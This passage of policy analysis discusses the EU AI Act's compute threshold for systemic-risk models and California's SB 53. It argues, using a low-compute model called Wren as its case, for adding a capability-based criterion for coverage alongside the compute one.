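Critics of the European threshold have so far mostly objected that it covers too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The previous summer, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision.

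Raising the threshold would not affect Wren, which is already below it. Wren's coverage depends on the criteria for designating models by capability and impact. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but gave less priority to the systemic-risk criteria. That makes sense if the immediate problem is that many ordinary models are above 10²⁵ FLOP, but it leaves for later the part of the law best suited to a breakthrough that needs little compute.

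Defenders and critics of compute thresholds agree that the figures need updating. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53's value will depend partly on whether California keeps updating its definition of "frontier". The Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The European Commission suggests in a Q&A that it could add thresholds as well as change the present one.

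The most useful addition would be a second criterion for coverage, based on what a model can do. Legislators could keep the compute threshold and also cover any developer whose own tests show that a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold. Small companies with ordinary models would still have no obligations under the law, but Wren's developer would have had to notify the state in June. A company could avoid this duty by not testing, so the rule would work better if outside researchers and employees could also report what a model can do. SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but only at companies that have passed the compute threshold.
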